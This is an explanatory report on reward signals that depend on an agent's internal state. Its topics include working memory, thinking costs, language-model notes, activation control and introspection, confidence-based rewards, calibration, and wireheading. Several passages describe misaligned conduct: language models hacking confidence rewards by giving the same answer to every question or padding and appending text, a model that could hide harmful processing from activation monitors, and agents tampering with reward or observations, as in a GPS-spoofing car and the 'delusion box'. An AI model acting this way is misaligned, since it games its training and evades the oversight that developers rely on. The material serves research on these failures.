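Their agent learns to control part of its cognitive architecture from an external reward. The reward depends only on the answers, so it would be the same for any slot contents that led to those answers. This makes it more plausible that the simulated bird from earlier sections could have learned to remember which corridors it had checked from a reward given only for eating.

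### Why long memories are hard to learn

External reward worked less well when the agent had to remember a longer series. Todd and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people responded to letters that followed hidden rules. Over 60,000 steps, people became sensitive to patterns of two and three letters but not to patterns of four. The model, which received a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, had the same limit, and giving it a third memory slot made no difference.

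The gating actor and the motor actor are hard to train because each depends on the other. The gating actor gets no reward for storing a cue until the motor actor has learned what to do with it, and the motor actor can learn this only when the cue is still in memory. If an untrained gating actor has a 50% chance of keeping an item at each step, a cue survives two steps 25% of the time, four steps about 6% of the time and ten steps about 0.1% of the time.

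With more slots, an agent is more likely to keep a cue in memory, but it has more to learn. In the 12-AX task, the current symbol and the contents of two full slots can each be any of eight symbols, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 internal states. Four slots make 32,768, and the model has to learn about each state separately. Todd and colleagues suggest that people can hold only about four items in working memory because it would take too long to learn to use more. Their simulations showed diminishing returns from extra slots, but the exact number depended on how they set up the model.

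If the designer knew which cue was worth keeping, a reward for holding it in memory could overcome this difficulty, because the gating actor would learn to keep the cue before the motor actor learned to use it.

### The value of thinking for longer

An agent can also choose whether to act now or think first. Suppose it would succeed 60% of the time if it acted immediately. One step of thought raises this to 75%, and a second raises it to 80%. Success gives a reward of 1, and each step of thought subtracts 0.10 from the reward.

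| Steps of thought | Chance of success | Total cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The value of a computation is the improvement it brings, minus the penalty for performing it. The first step is worth 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the second is worth 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.10 = −0.05. The agent should therefore take the first step and then stop.

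Thinking helps only if it might change what the agent does. For example, an agent might have one option that succeeds 60% of the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Without thinking, it should take the first option, because the second succeeds only 50% of the time on average. If a step of thought reveals the second option's success rate, the agent can take that option when the rate is 90% and the first option otherwise. Its overall chance of success is then 75%, the average of 90% and 60%. But if the second option's possible rates were 55% and 45%, the agent would take the first option whatever it learned, so thinking would not help.

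An agent that considers only the next thinking step can stop too early. If each step carries a penalty of 0.10, and the first raises the chance of success from 60% to 65% and the second raises it to 85%, the first step alone would lower the expected result by 0.05. Taking both steps would raise it from 0.60 to 0.65. To account for this, the agent needs a value function for states of partly finished thought, just as the can-collecting robot needed one to account for the later benefit of recharging.

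An agent rewarded only for success can learn to stop thinking if it discounts delayed rewards. With a discount rate of 0.9 per step of thought, the expected rewards in the first example are 0.60 for no steps, 0.675 for one and 0.648 for two, so the agent should again stop after one step. With a discount rate of 0.99, they are 0.60, about 0.74 and 0.78, so it should take both steps.

The designer may be concerned about resources rather than delay, since thinking uses electricity and processors that other programs need. This use does not affect whether an answer is right, but the designer can discourage it by subtracting 0.10 from the reward for each step of thought. The penalty depends on an internal action, so the agent now has an internal-state reward and uses it to learn when to stop thinking. This example fits Sutton and Barto's claim better than the working-memory model does, because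 a reward based only on the answers could not teach the agent to save electricity.

The designer still has to set the penalty correctly. At 0.20 a step, the first step of thought would reduce the agent's total reward by 0.05, and the agent would stop thinking altogether. If the agent can choose between a small computation and one that uses ten times as much electricity, and both count as one step, the penalty encourages it to use the larger one.

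### Notes and reasoning in language models

Similar choices arise for a language model that keeps notes on a long conversation. Say a user mentions in March that she lives in Leeds and in June that she has moved to York. The model can add a note, replace the old one or leave its notes unchanged. If a developer rewards the model for correctly answering "Where does she live?", replacing the note or adding a dated one could work. If the developer also asks where she lived in spring, only a model that kept both facts could reliably answer both questions. As with the notes that SEAL trained a model to write, the reward depends only on the answers, so what the model learns to remember depends on the developer's questions.

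Rewarding only the final answer also makes it hard to tell which notes helped. If the model makes 50 decisions about its notes and then answers one question, a simple training method would make all 50 decisions more likely after a right answer, even if only one mattered. The developer could instead have a second model grade each note as soon as the first model writes it, and use the grade as an immediate reward that depends on the contents of the memory.

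If the model is also rewarded for each note a grader approves, it could earn reward by writing notes that don't help with any question. If a right answer earns 1 and each approved note earns 0.02, 50 trivial notes earn as much as a right answer. A penalty for each note discourages this. If each note lowers the reward by 0.01, the model should keep one only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. The penalty doesn't identify the useful notes, but it encourages the model to remove the others, which a reward for answers alone might not do.

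Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can make the reward depend on the length of that reasoning as well as on the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, minus 0.001 for every word the reasoning runs over or under a requested length of 500 words. A model that finds the answer after 300 words earns 0.8 if it stops there, but 1 if it adds 200 words of padding. Penalizing only the words above 500 would remove the reason for padding.

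A model may be poor at measuring the length of its own reasoning. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on whether language models can monitor and control their own processing, cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could not detect how long its reasoning was. Training can still shorten a model's reasoning, because a separate program can count the words. But a model that has to stop at whatever length a user asks for needs some way to track how much it has written.

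### A robot rewarded for easy recall

In *Emotion as an emergent phenomenon of the neuro-computational energy regulation mechanism*, Kirtay, Vannucci and colleagues (2019) based an agent's reward entirely on its own memory. The memory was a small neural network that had stored five black-and-white pictures of letters and digits, each with 400 pixels. When the agent looked at a picture, the network changed pixels until it settled into a stable pattern, which was often one of the stored pictures. The researchers didn't measure electricity use but estimated the energy needed for recall by counting the pixels that differed between the picture and the final pattern.

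The agent could look at any of 20 pictures, including the five stored ones, damaged copies of them and some new ones. Its reward depended only on how much energy each picture took to recall. It received 1 if a picture took no more energy than the previous one, and −1 if it took more.

In simulation, the agent usually ended up looking at one or more of the stored pictures, which it could recall without changing any pixels. With one learning rate, its policy moved to a picture that was easier to recall in 95.5% of cases after 200 training steps and in all cases after 1,000. With a lower learning rate, it did so in 79.5% and 84% of cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with iCub, a humanoid robot that moved its eyes and neck to look at pictures on a screen. Its policy moved to an easier picture in 80% of cases after 400 steps and 90% after 800.

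Kirtay and colleagues interpret the preference for easily recalled pictures as something like an emotional attachment. The reward has the opposite effect to curiosity, because the agent learns to look at what it already knows. This would hinder an agent that still had a lot to learn. A designer could reward a useful task and give recall energy a smaller weight, so that the agent has a reason to do the task with less computation.

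The reward also depends only on whether the energy goes up or down, not on how much it changes. An agent could therefore cycle through pictures that take 60, 40, 20 and 0 units of energy and then return to the first. It would earn 1 for each of the three falls and lose 1 for the rise, a total of 2 per cycle, although the energy ends up where it started. If the reward were the size of the fall, as in the drive-reduction theory, the rewards in each cycle would add up to zero without discounting.

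The iCub settled into a cycle of four pictures, in which the average energy fell on three moves and rose on the fourth. Without noise, it would have earned more by staying on one picture, because the energy would never rise and every step would earn 1. But lighting and reflections made the energy vary even when the robot looked at the same picture twice, so staying put sometimes earned −1. Kirtay and colleagues say this is why the robot did not learn to keep looking at the easiest picture.

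This robot's reward depends on its internal state, but it has no internal actions. It can move its eyes, but it cannot store a picture, delete one or change how its memory works. It learns to regulate the load on its memory by moving its eyes, much as an animal regulates its blood sugar by eating. This control is indirect and weaker than the working-memory agent's control over its slots.

### Can language models control their own activations?

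Unlike notes and written reasoning, a language model's activations are not visible to readers. Researchers have tested whether models can change them on request.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, an experiment from neuroscience. In the human version, a person looks at something frightening, such as a picture of a spider, while a computer turns their brain activity into a "fear score" shown on a screen. The person then tries to lower the score by whatever mental strategy works.

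The researchers gave language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a list of sentences about moral and immoral behavior. Each sentence was labeled 0 or 1 based on the model's own activations when it processed the sentence. These activations are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the label depended on where the point fell along one chosen direction. They then asked the model either to predict the label of a new sentence or to write a sentence that would produce a given label.

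They measured control by using Cohen's d to compare the model's activations when it aimed for 1 and when it aimed for 0. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages were 2 and 0.5 and the spread was 1, d would be 1.5. Control improved as the model saw more examples, up to 256. It was greatest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, and weaker for directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in the activations.

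The control was also imprecise. Asking a model to move its activations in one direction often moved them in others. For some of the directions along which activations varied most, asking for a different direction usually had a larger effect than asking for that direction itself. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of what goes on inside them.

A model can pass the writing test by writing about something moral or immoral, since the words change its activations. Ji-An and colleagues therefore designed another version in which they supplied the sentence. Lindsey (2025) writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that even then, the activations might change because the model is preparing to write something similar to the examples, not because it is controlling its activations for their own sake.

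Lindsey tried to reduce this problem by asking Claude models to copy out a sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations matched a pattern associated with the word. In every model, the match was stronger on average when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even when told not to think about the word, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words.

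These results measure the average strength of an effect, so they don't show how often models succeed at control. The effect also varied considerably across words and sentences. Less capable models typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions than more capable ones, which suggests that this ability doesn't simply grow with general capability. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, however, the trace of the word disappeared by the network's last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what they wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the trace was still present in the last layer.

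Lindsey obtained very similar results when he replaced the instruction with "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded". When he made the reward depend on whether the user thought about aquariums, the effect was much weaker or absent. The models were therefore responding to more than the words "aquariums" and "rewarded" in the prompt.

The prompt only promised a reward. The models never received one, and nothing in the experiment trained them. The results show that describing a reward can change a model's activations, but not that a model can learn to control them through reward. The model may also be using the same mechanism it uses to talk about a subject, with that mechanism partly active while it writes about something else.

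Control would be easier to improve within a conversation if models could tell what their activations were doing. Lindsey tested whether they can by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models made no false reports.

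Later work confirms part of this finding. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models. They found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it, and that the models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. A model with this ability could detect a change in its activations but might lack the information needed to correct it.

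Reinforcement learning doesn't require this kind of self-knowledge, because the training algorithm can adjust a model's activations even if the model can't report them. If a developer made the reward depend on the activations, the model might learn much finer control over them than it shows when simply asked to control them. Ji-An and colleagues warn that a model with such control could hide harmful processing from safety tools that monitor its activations. A reward computed from those activations could train the model to do this.

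## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A program can check a language model's answers only if somebody has supplied the correct answers or tests. In 2025 several research groups tried to do without these by rewarding models for being confident. A model tends to be more confident when it is right, so the groups hoped that training it to prefer its most confident answers would also make it more accurate.

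When a language model is rewarded for its own confidence, a program calculates that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or from how often it repeats an answer. The model can't set the reward at will, as models could when they graded themselves in Africa and Ting's experiments. But training can still raise the reward without improving the answers, because it changes the model's probabilities.

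### Measures of confidence

A token is a word or part of a word. Entropy measures how spread out a language model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p ln p

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The entropy reward is the average entropy over the response with its sign reversed:

r = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ

where T is the number of tokens in the response and Hₜ is the entropy before token t.

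Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a different measure, called self-certainty, in a method they named Intuitor:

r = −(1/(T × V)) Σ ln(V × p)

Here V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the sum runs over all of those tokens at every position in the response. Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probabilities become less uniform.

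The two measures can disagree. The table gives both for a single position and a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

An entropy reward favors the second row, where one token is clearly the most likely. Self-certainty favors the third, where two tokens tie but the others have almost no probability.

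Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and reward agreement:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Majority voting rewards a model for giving its most common answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Strictly speaking, the reward is external, because a program can compute it from the answers alone. This report includes it because the votes estimate how strongly the model favors each answer, which is internal. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) combines voting with entropy. Its method groups the model's responses by meaning and rewards low entropy across the groups, so different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.

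### One training step

In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, each training step used 128 problems, and the model wrote seven solutions to each. A program scored every solution for self-certainty and then compared it with the other solutions to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The training algorithm, GRPO, makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A small penalty limits how far the model moves from its original behavior.

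Majority voting uses the same step with a different reward. Suppose a model solves a problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. Solutions ending in 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each solution ending in 12 has an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others has −1.29. If the right answer is 15, this step makes the model less likely to give it. If all eight solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the problem has no further effect on training, even if the answer is wrong.

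### Gains without an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its percentage scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500, and two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
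| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answers | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

As a reward, majority voting did almost as well as an answer key in mathematics. Self-certainty did slightly worse there but better at coding, which the model had not practiced. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because self-certainty depends on the whole solution and encourages more detailed reasoning, while an answer key depends only on the result.

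The model trained for self-certainty made its gains early. After ten steps, it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than in the final results. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but at first it wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Much of its gain must have come from learning to give a readable answer.

The largest gains came from majority voting. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses to find the most common answer and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell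 from 29.1% to 27.7%. Gains were smaller for LLaMA3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from another family, whose average over four benchmarks rose from 26.8% to 35.0%.

Entropy rewards also worked at first. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models only for low entropy and reported gains for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on mathematics and science benchmarks. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that ten training steps on a single unlabeled example could match or beat reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, and the paper concludes that lowering entropy reshapes the model's probabilities without adding knowledge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method that lowers entropy while the model is answering, without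 changing the model.

### The arithmetic of sharpening

Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common still, an effect called sharpening. Suppose a model faces 100 questions that don't influence one another, and each has only two answers that the model ever gives. It answers 70 of the questions correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

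Training toward the most common answer eventually makes the model always right on the 70 questions and always wrong on the 30. Its accuracy rises to 70%, although it has learned no new answers. With 40 easier questions and 60 harder ones, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the probabilities change. If p is the probability of the most common answer and training continues until it has fully adapted to the current votes, the new probability is

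p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the algorithm penalizes changes to the model. In other words, the odds of the most common answer are multiplied by k. An actual training step moves only part of the way. With k = 2, a probability of 60% becomes 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

| Rounds of training | 70 easier, 30 harder | 40 easier, 60 harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 48% |
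| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 43% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% |
| Limit | 70% | 40% |

The reward looks equally good in both columns because the model increasingly agrees with itself. An answer key is needed to tell which column describes the model. In this example, training helps if the most common answer is right on more than half of the questions.

The number of possible answers also affects whether sharpening helps. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are split equally among three alternatives, each wrong answer appears 20% of the time. The right answer is then the most common, so sharpening raises accuracy on that question to 100%. Zuo and colleagues found that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to AIME 2024, so a model can be right far less than half the time and still benefit.

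They also found that the most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards matched those from an answer key. Most responses were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the most common answer and correctly received 0. The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose that out of ten responses, two give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the only answer to earn a reward is wrong, and training makes the right one less likely.

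Chance also affects the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong from those on which the vote is wrong only because the sample is small. If there are two possible answers and each response has a 60% chance of being right, three responses produce a wrong majority 35% of the time, and seven do so 29% of the time. Taking more samples solves the small-sample problem but can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

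He and colleagues tested sharpening directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 problems, training only reinforced the answer the model was already most likely to give, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

But training on one question also affects the model's answers to others. On AMC, another set of competition problems, Zuo and colleagues' smaller model ended with an average score more than 20 points above its original majority-vote score. If training only sharpened the answers to each question separately, that original score would have been the limit, like the 70% in the first example.

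### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B when its answer to a problem matched the one it gave most often. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), it improved at the same rate as a model trained with correct answers until somewhere between steps 400 and 600. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

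Always answering 0 is optimal under this reward, because a model that does so always agrees with itself and earns 1 on every question. A model that is unsure about some questions earns less. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, but training with this reward had led it to ignore that result and give 0 as its final answer.

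Rewards based on token probabilities can fail sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty and two entropy rewards to train several models on the same kind of mathematics problems that Zhao and colleagues used. Most models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below where they started. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following and only a little to better reasoning. They also found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. These words often come where a model spreads probability over many possible next words and may be about to correct itself, so a reward for certainty discourages them.

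Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. This suggests that ordinary instruction training could produce part of the improvement reported for untrained models. That explanation doesn't account for all the positive results, since Zuo and colleagues also improved models that had already been trained extensively.

He and colleagues' study from 2026 is the broadest test of whether the gains last. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five confidence rewards and adjusted the training settings separately for each. All five rewards raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

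- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. A response of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 can halve its average by adding 100 tokens that merely repeat something predictable.
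- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and lasted through a full pass over the training data.

The slower decline of self-certainty helps explain why Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking in their main experiment. It appeared when they used a fixed copy of the original model to compute self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Updating the scoring model along with the trained one prevented this trick, but results from He and colleagues suggest that such updating doesn't prevent an eventual decline.

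Developers can stop training before the decline, but the method Shafayat and colleagues recommend for choosing when to stop still needs a small set of questions with known answers. A study by He and colleagues found that models that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training with correct answers, so a short majority-voting run can help developers choose which model to train.

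Researchers have also tried to make the rewards harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) words each question in two ways and bases the reward on agreement between the answers. In its tests on three Qwen models, this method stayed stable while ordinary majority voting declined sharply. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on phrasing, but a model that answers 0 to everything would still give matching answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether gains from rewarding average self-certainty last. It instead rewards solutions by comparing selected parts of their certainty scores with those of other solutions.

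### Why more questions can cause collapse

With majority voting, He and colleagues found that training on more data made models less reliable, although more data usually helps. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, giving three answers to each, and training rewards the most common one. If the model answers yes with probability p, the average push toward yes is

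F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. The pushes toward yes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out. If chance raises both probabilities by 0.02, the pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039. Together they now favor yes, so the next training steps strengthen the bias.

When the model is already confident, the same accidental shift toward yes corrects itself. If its probabilities of yes rise from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.92 and 0.12, the pushes become about +0.062 and −0.080, so the model moves back toward no. This correction happens when the probabilities are more extreme than about 0.79 and 0.21. A model is therefore vulnerable to these shifts until training has made it confident about most of its questions.

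With more questions, each one comes up less often and takes longer to leave the vulnerable range. But a general bias toward yes grows at every step, because all the questions contribute to it. With enough questions, the bias takes over before the model has settled on separate answers. In one set of Ding's simulations this happened at about 540 questions, but the threshold ranged from 60 to nearly 9,000 depending on how strongly the questions were linked.

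Ding also trained a small network to compare two sums of three digits. One version, designed so that no change could push all its answers the same way, never collapsed. It began to collapse when Ding put back a shared bias that could push them all together. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but the theory was less successful at predicting individual cases. Its best prediction from the untrained network matched the usual outcome in 71% of cases, and the network collapsed more often than predicted.

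An obvious remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers across questions. In Ding's small network, this kept yes and no answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Training on some questions can also improve a model's answers to others. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong and trained the model toward those answers. It became more consistently wrong on the 32 problems, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems rose. The rewards are unlikely to have taught it correct mathematics, but they may have improved its habits, such as writing out a solution in full, or made it more consistent on problems where its most common answer was right.

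Even a reward unrelated to the answers can appear to work. Ding cites *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, for the finding that random rewards can improve some models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites the same study and adds that gains may also come from contamination, where a model has already seen the benchmark questions during its original training.

A higher score after training for confidence is therefore weak evidence that confidence helped. A better test is to train an identical model with random rewards and compare the two. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training with random rewards collapsed, while training with self-certainty steadily improved the model. This supports their method for the model they tested. Other results need similar tests, especially those from Qwen2.5-Math, the model with the largest gains. Zhang and colleagues found that it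 kept improving as training continued instead of showing the usual decline.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggests a reason why inaccurate votes may do less harm than expected. Each training step combines many questions, so the harm depends on whether the errors push the model in the same direction. If one wrong vote makes the model slightly more likely to forget a minus sign and another makes it slightly less likely, the two partly cancel. Errors that share a bias, such as a preference for the answer 0, add up.

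These experiments mostly used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the longest tests used some of the smallest models. A larger model whose most probable answers are more often right would have more to gain from sharpening, but less left to learn this way. It could also still earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

A reward can depend on confidence without favoring certainty if it also depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a probability, q, that it is correct. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the developer can subtract the squared error of the stated probability:

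r = c − (q − c)²

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from 2025, uses a reward of this form. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's statement affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, because an honest probability gives the best average score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

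| Stated probability | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Confidence that exceeds the model's accuracy therefore lowers its reward. The model can write any number, but it gains only when that number matches how often it is right, which it can't set directly. If it is right with probability p and reports p honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it can raise its reward by becoming more accurate. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the reward from 0.36 to 0.64.

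Squaring the error is important. If the penalty were the distance between q and c, its average at p = 0.6 would be 0.6 − 0.2q, so the model would do best by claiming to be certain.

The reward for a right answer is also necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a probability of 0. Under some proper scoring rules, this strategy can still beat an accurate statement of confidence even with the reward for correctness. Suppose the developer replaces the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and states that probability then earns 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by giving a certainly wrong answer with a probability of 0. With the squared error, it earns 0.16 on average by stating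 40%, which is more than the 0 for the wrong answer.

Calibration rewards require known correct answers, a requirement that confidence rewards were meant to avoid. A developer could instead score the stated probability against the model's own majority answer, but a model that always answered 0 and claimed to be certain would earn the full reward of 1 on every question.

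## Agents that act on the source of their own reward

A model that answers 0 to every question earns a high reward for agreeing with itself, even if it has no information about how that reward works. A more capable agent might have that information, and might change the internal state that sets its reward instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example from biology, in which Olds and Milner (1954) put an electrode into the pleasure center of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that activated it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. Acting on the source of one's own reward is called wireheading, after the wires in such experiments.

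The worry about artificial agents has three premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on an internal state.
2. The agent can change that state by means its designer didn't intend.
3. The agent's planning or learning registers that doing so pays.

According to the argument, if all three hold, the agent comes to pursue the internal state instead of what that state was supposed to represent.

Any internal-state reward satisfies the first premise by definition, but an external reward is not much safer in this respect, because a computer has to calculate it from sensor readings and an agent may be able to reach the sensors or the computer. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Whether an agent can change the relevant state depends on the kind of control it has.

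It is harder to say when an agent will find, through planning or learning, that tampering would increase its reward. The agent may never discover an effective way to tamper, or it may discover one and decline to use it. The premises also do not fully support the conclusion, since an agent can develop a habit of tampering without having reward as a goal that it would pursue by other means.

### A robot rewarded for a belief

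Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for believing that a room is clean. Cleaning the room subtracts 3 from the reward, and altering the belief directly subtracts 1. The robot can score each plan by whether it will believe the room is clean or by whether the room will actually be clean.

| Plan | Room afterward | Belief afterward | Scored by the belief | Scored by the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | Clean | Clean | 7 | 7 |
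| Alter the belief | Dirty | Clean | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | Dirty | Dirty | 0 | 0 |

If the score depends on the robot's belief about the room, altering the belief scores 9 and cleaning scores 7. If it depends on the room itself, cleaning still scores 7, but altering the belief scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Neither way of scoring requires the robot to be mistaken about the facts, since in both cases it can predict that altering the belief would leave the room dirty.

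The robot's reward depends on its belief about the room, however it makes its plans. A robot that scores plans by the actual state of the room therefore gives up 2 units of reward when it cleans. Much of the disagreement about wireheading is over whether real agents will score plans by the belief or by the actual state.

A designer could also make the belief harder to alter. If altering it subtracts more than 3 from the score, cleaning is the better choice under both ways of scoring. But if the robot moves to a larger room, where cleaning subtracts 8, altering the belief becomes the better choice again whenever it subtracts less than 8. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They look instead for agents that would have no reason to tamper.

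### Which idealized agents deceive themselves

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The agent observes everything through the box and can program it to change those observations in any way. The agents are modeled on AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could run such an agent, but it shows what an ideal learner would do.

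| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, as early as possible | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Produces observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Does not use it consistently |

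The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent expects if there is a box but it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box earns at least P on average, because it earns 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone earns at most Pr + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

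P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.67 when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9, so an agent that already does well needs stronger evidence.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If two false observations would satisfy the goal and honest work would take ten steps, the agent should try the box whenever P is above 1/256.

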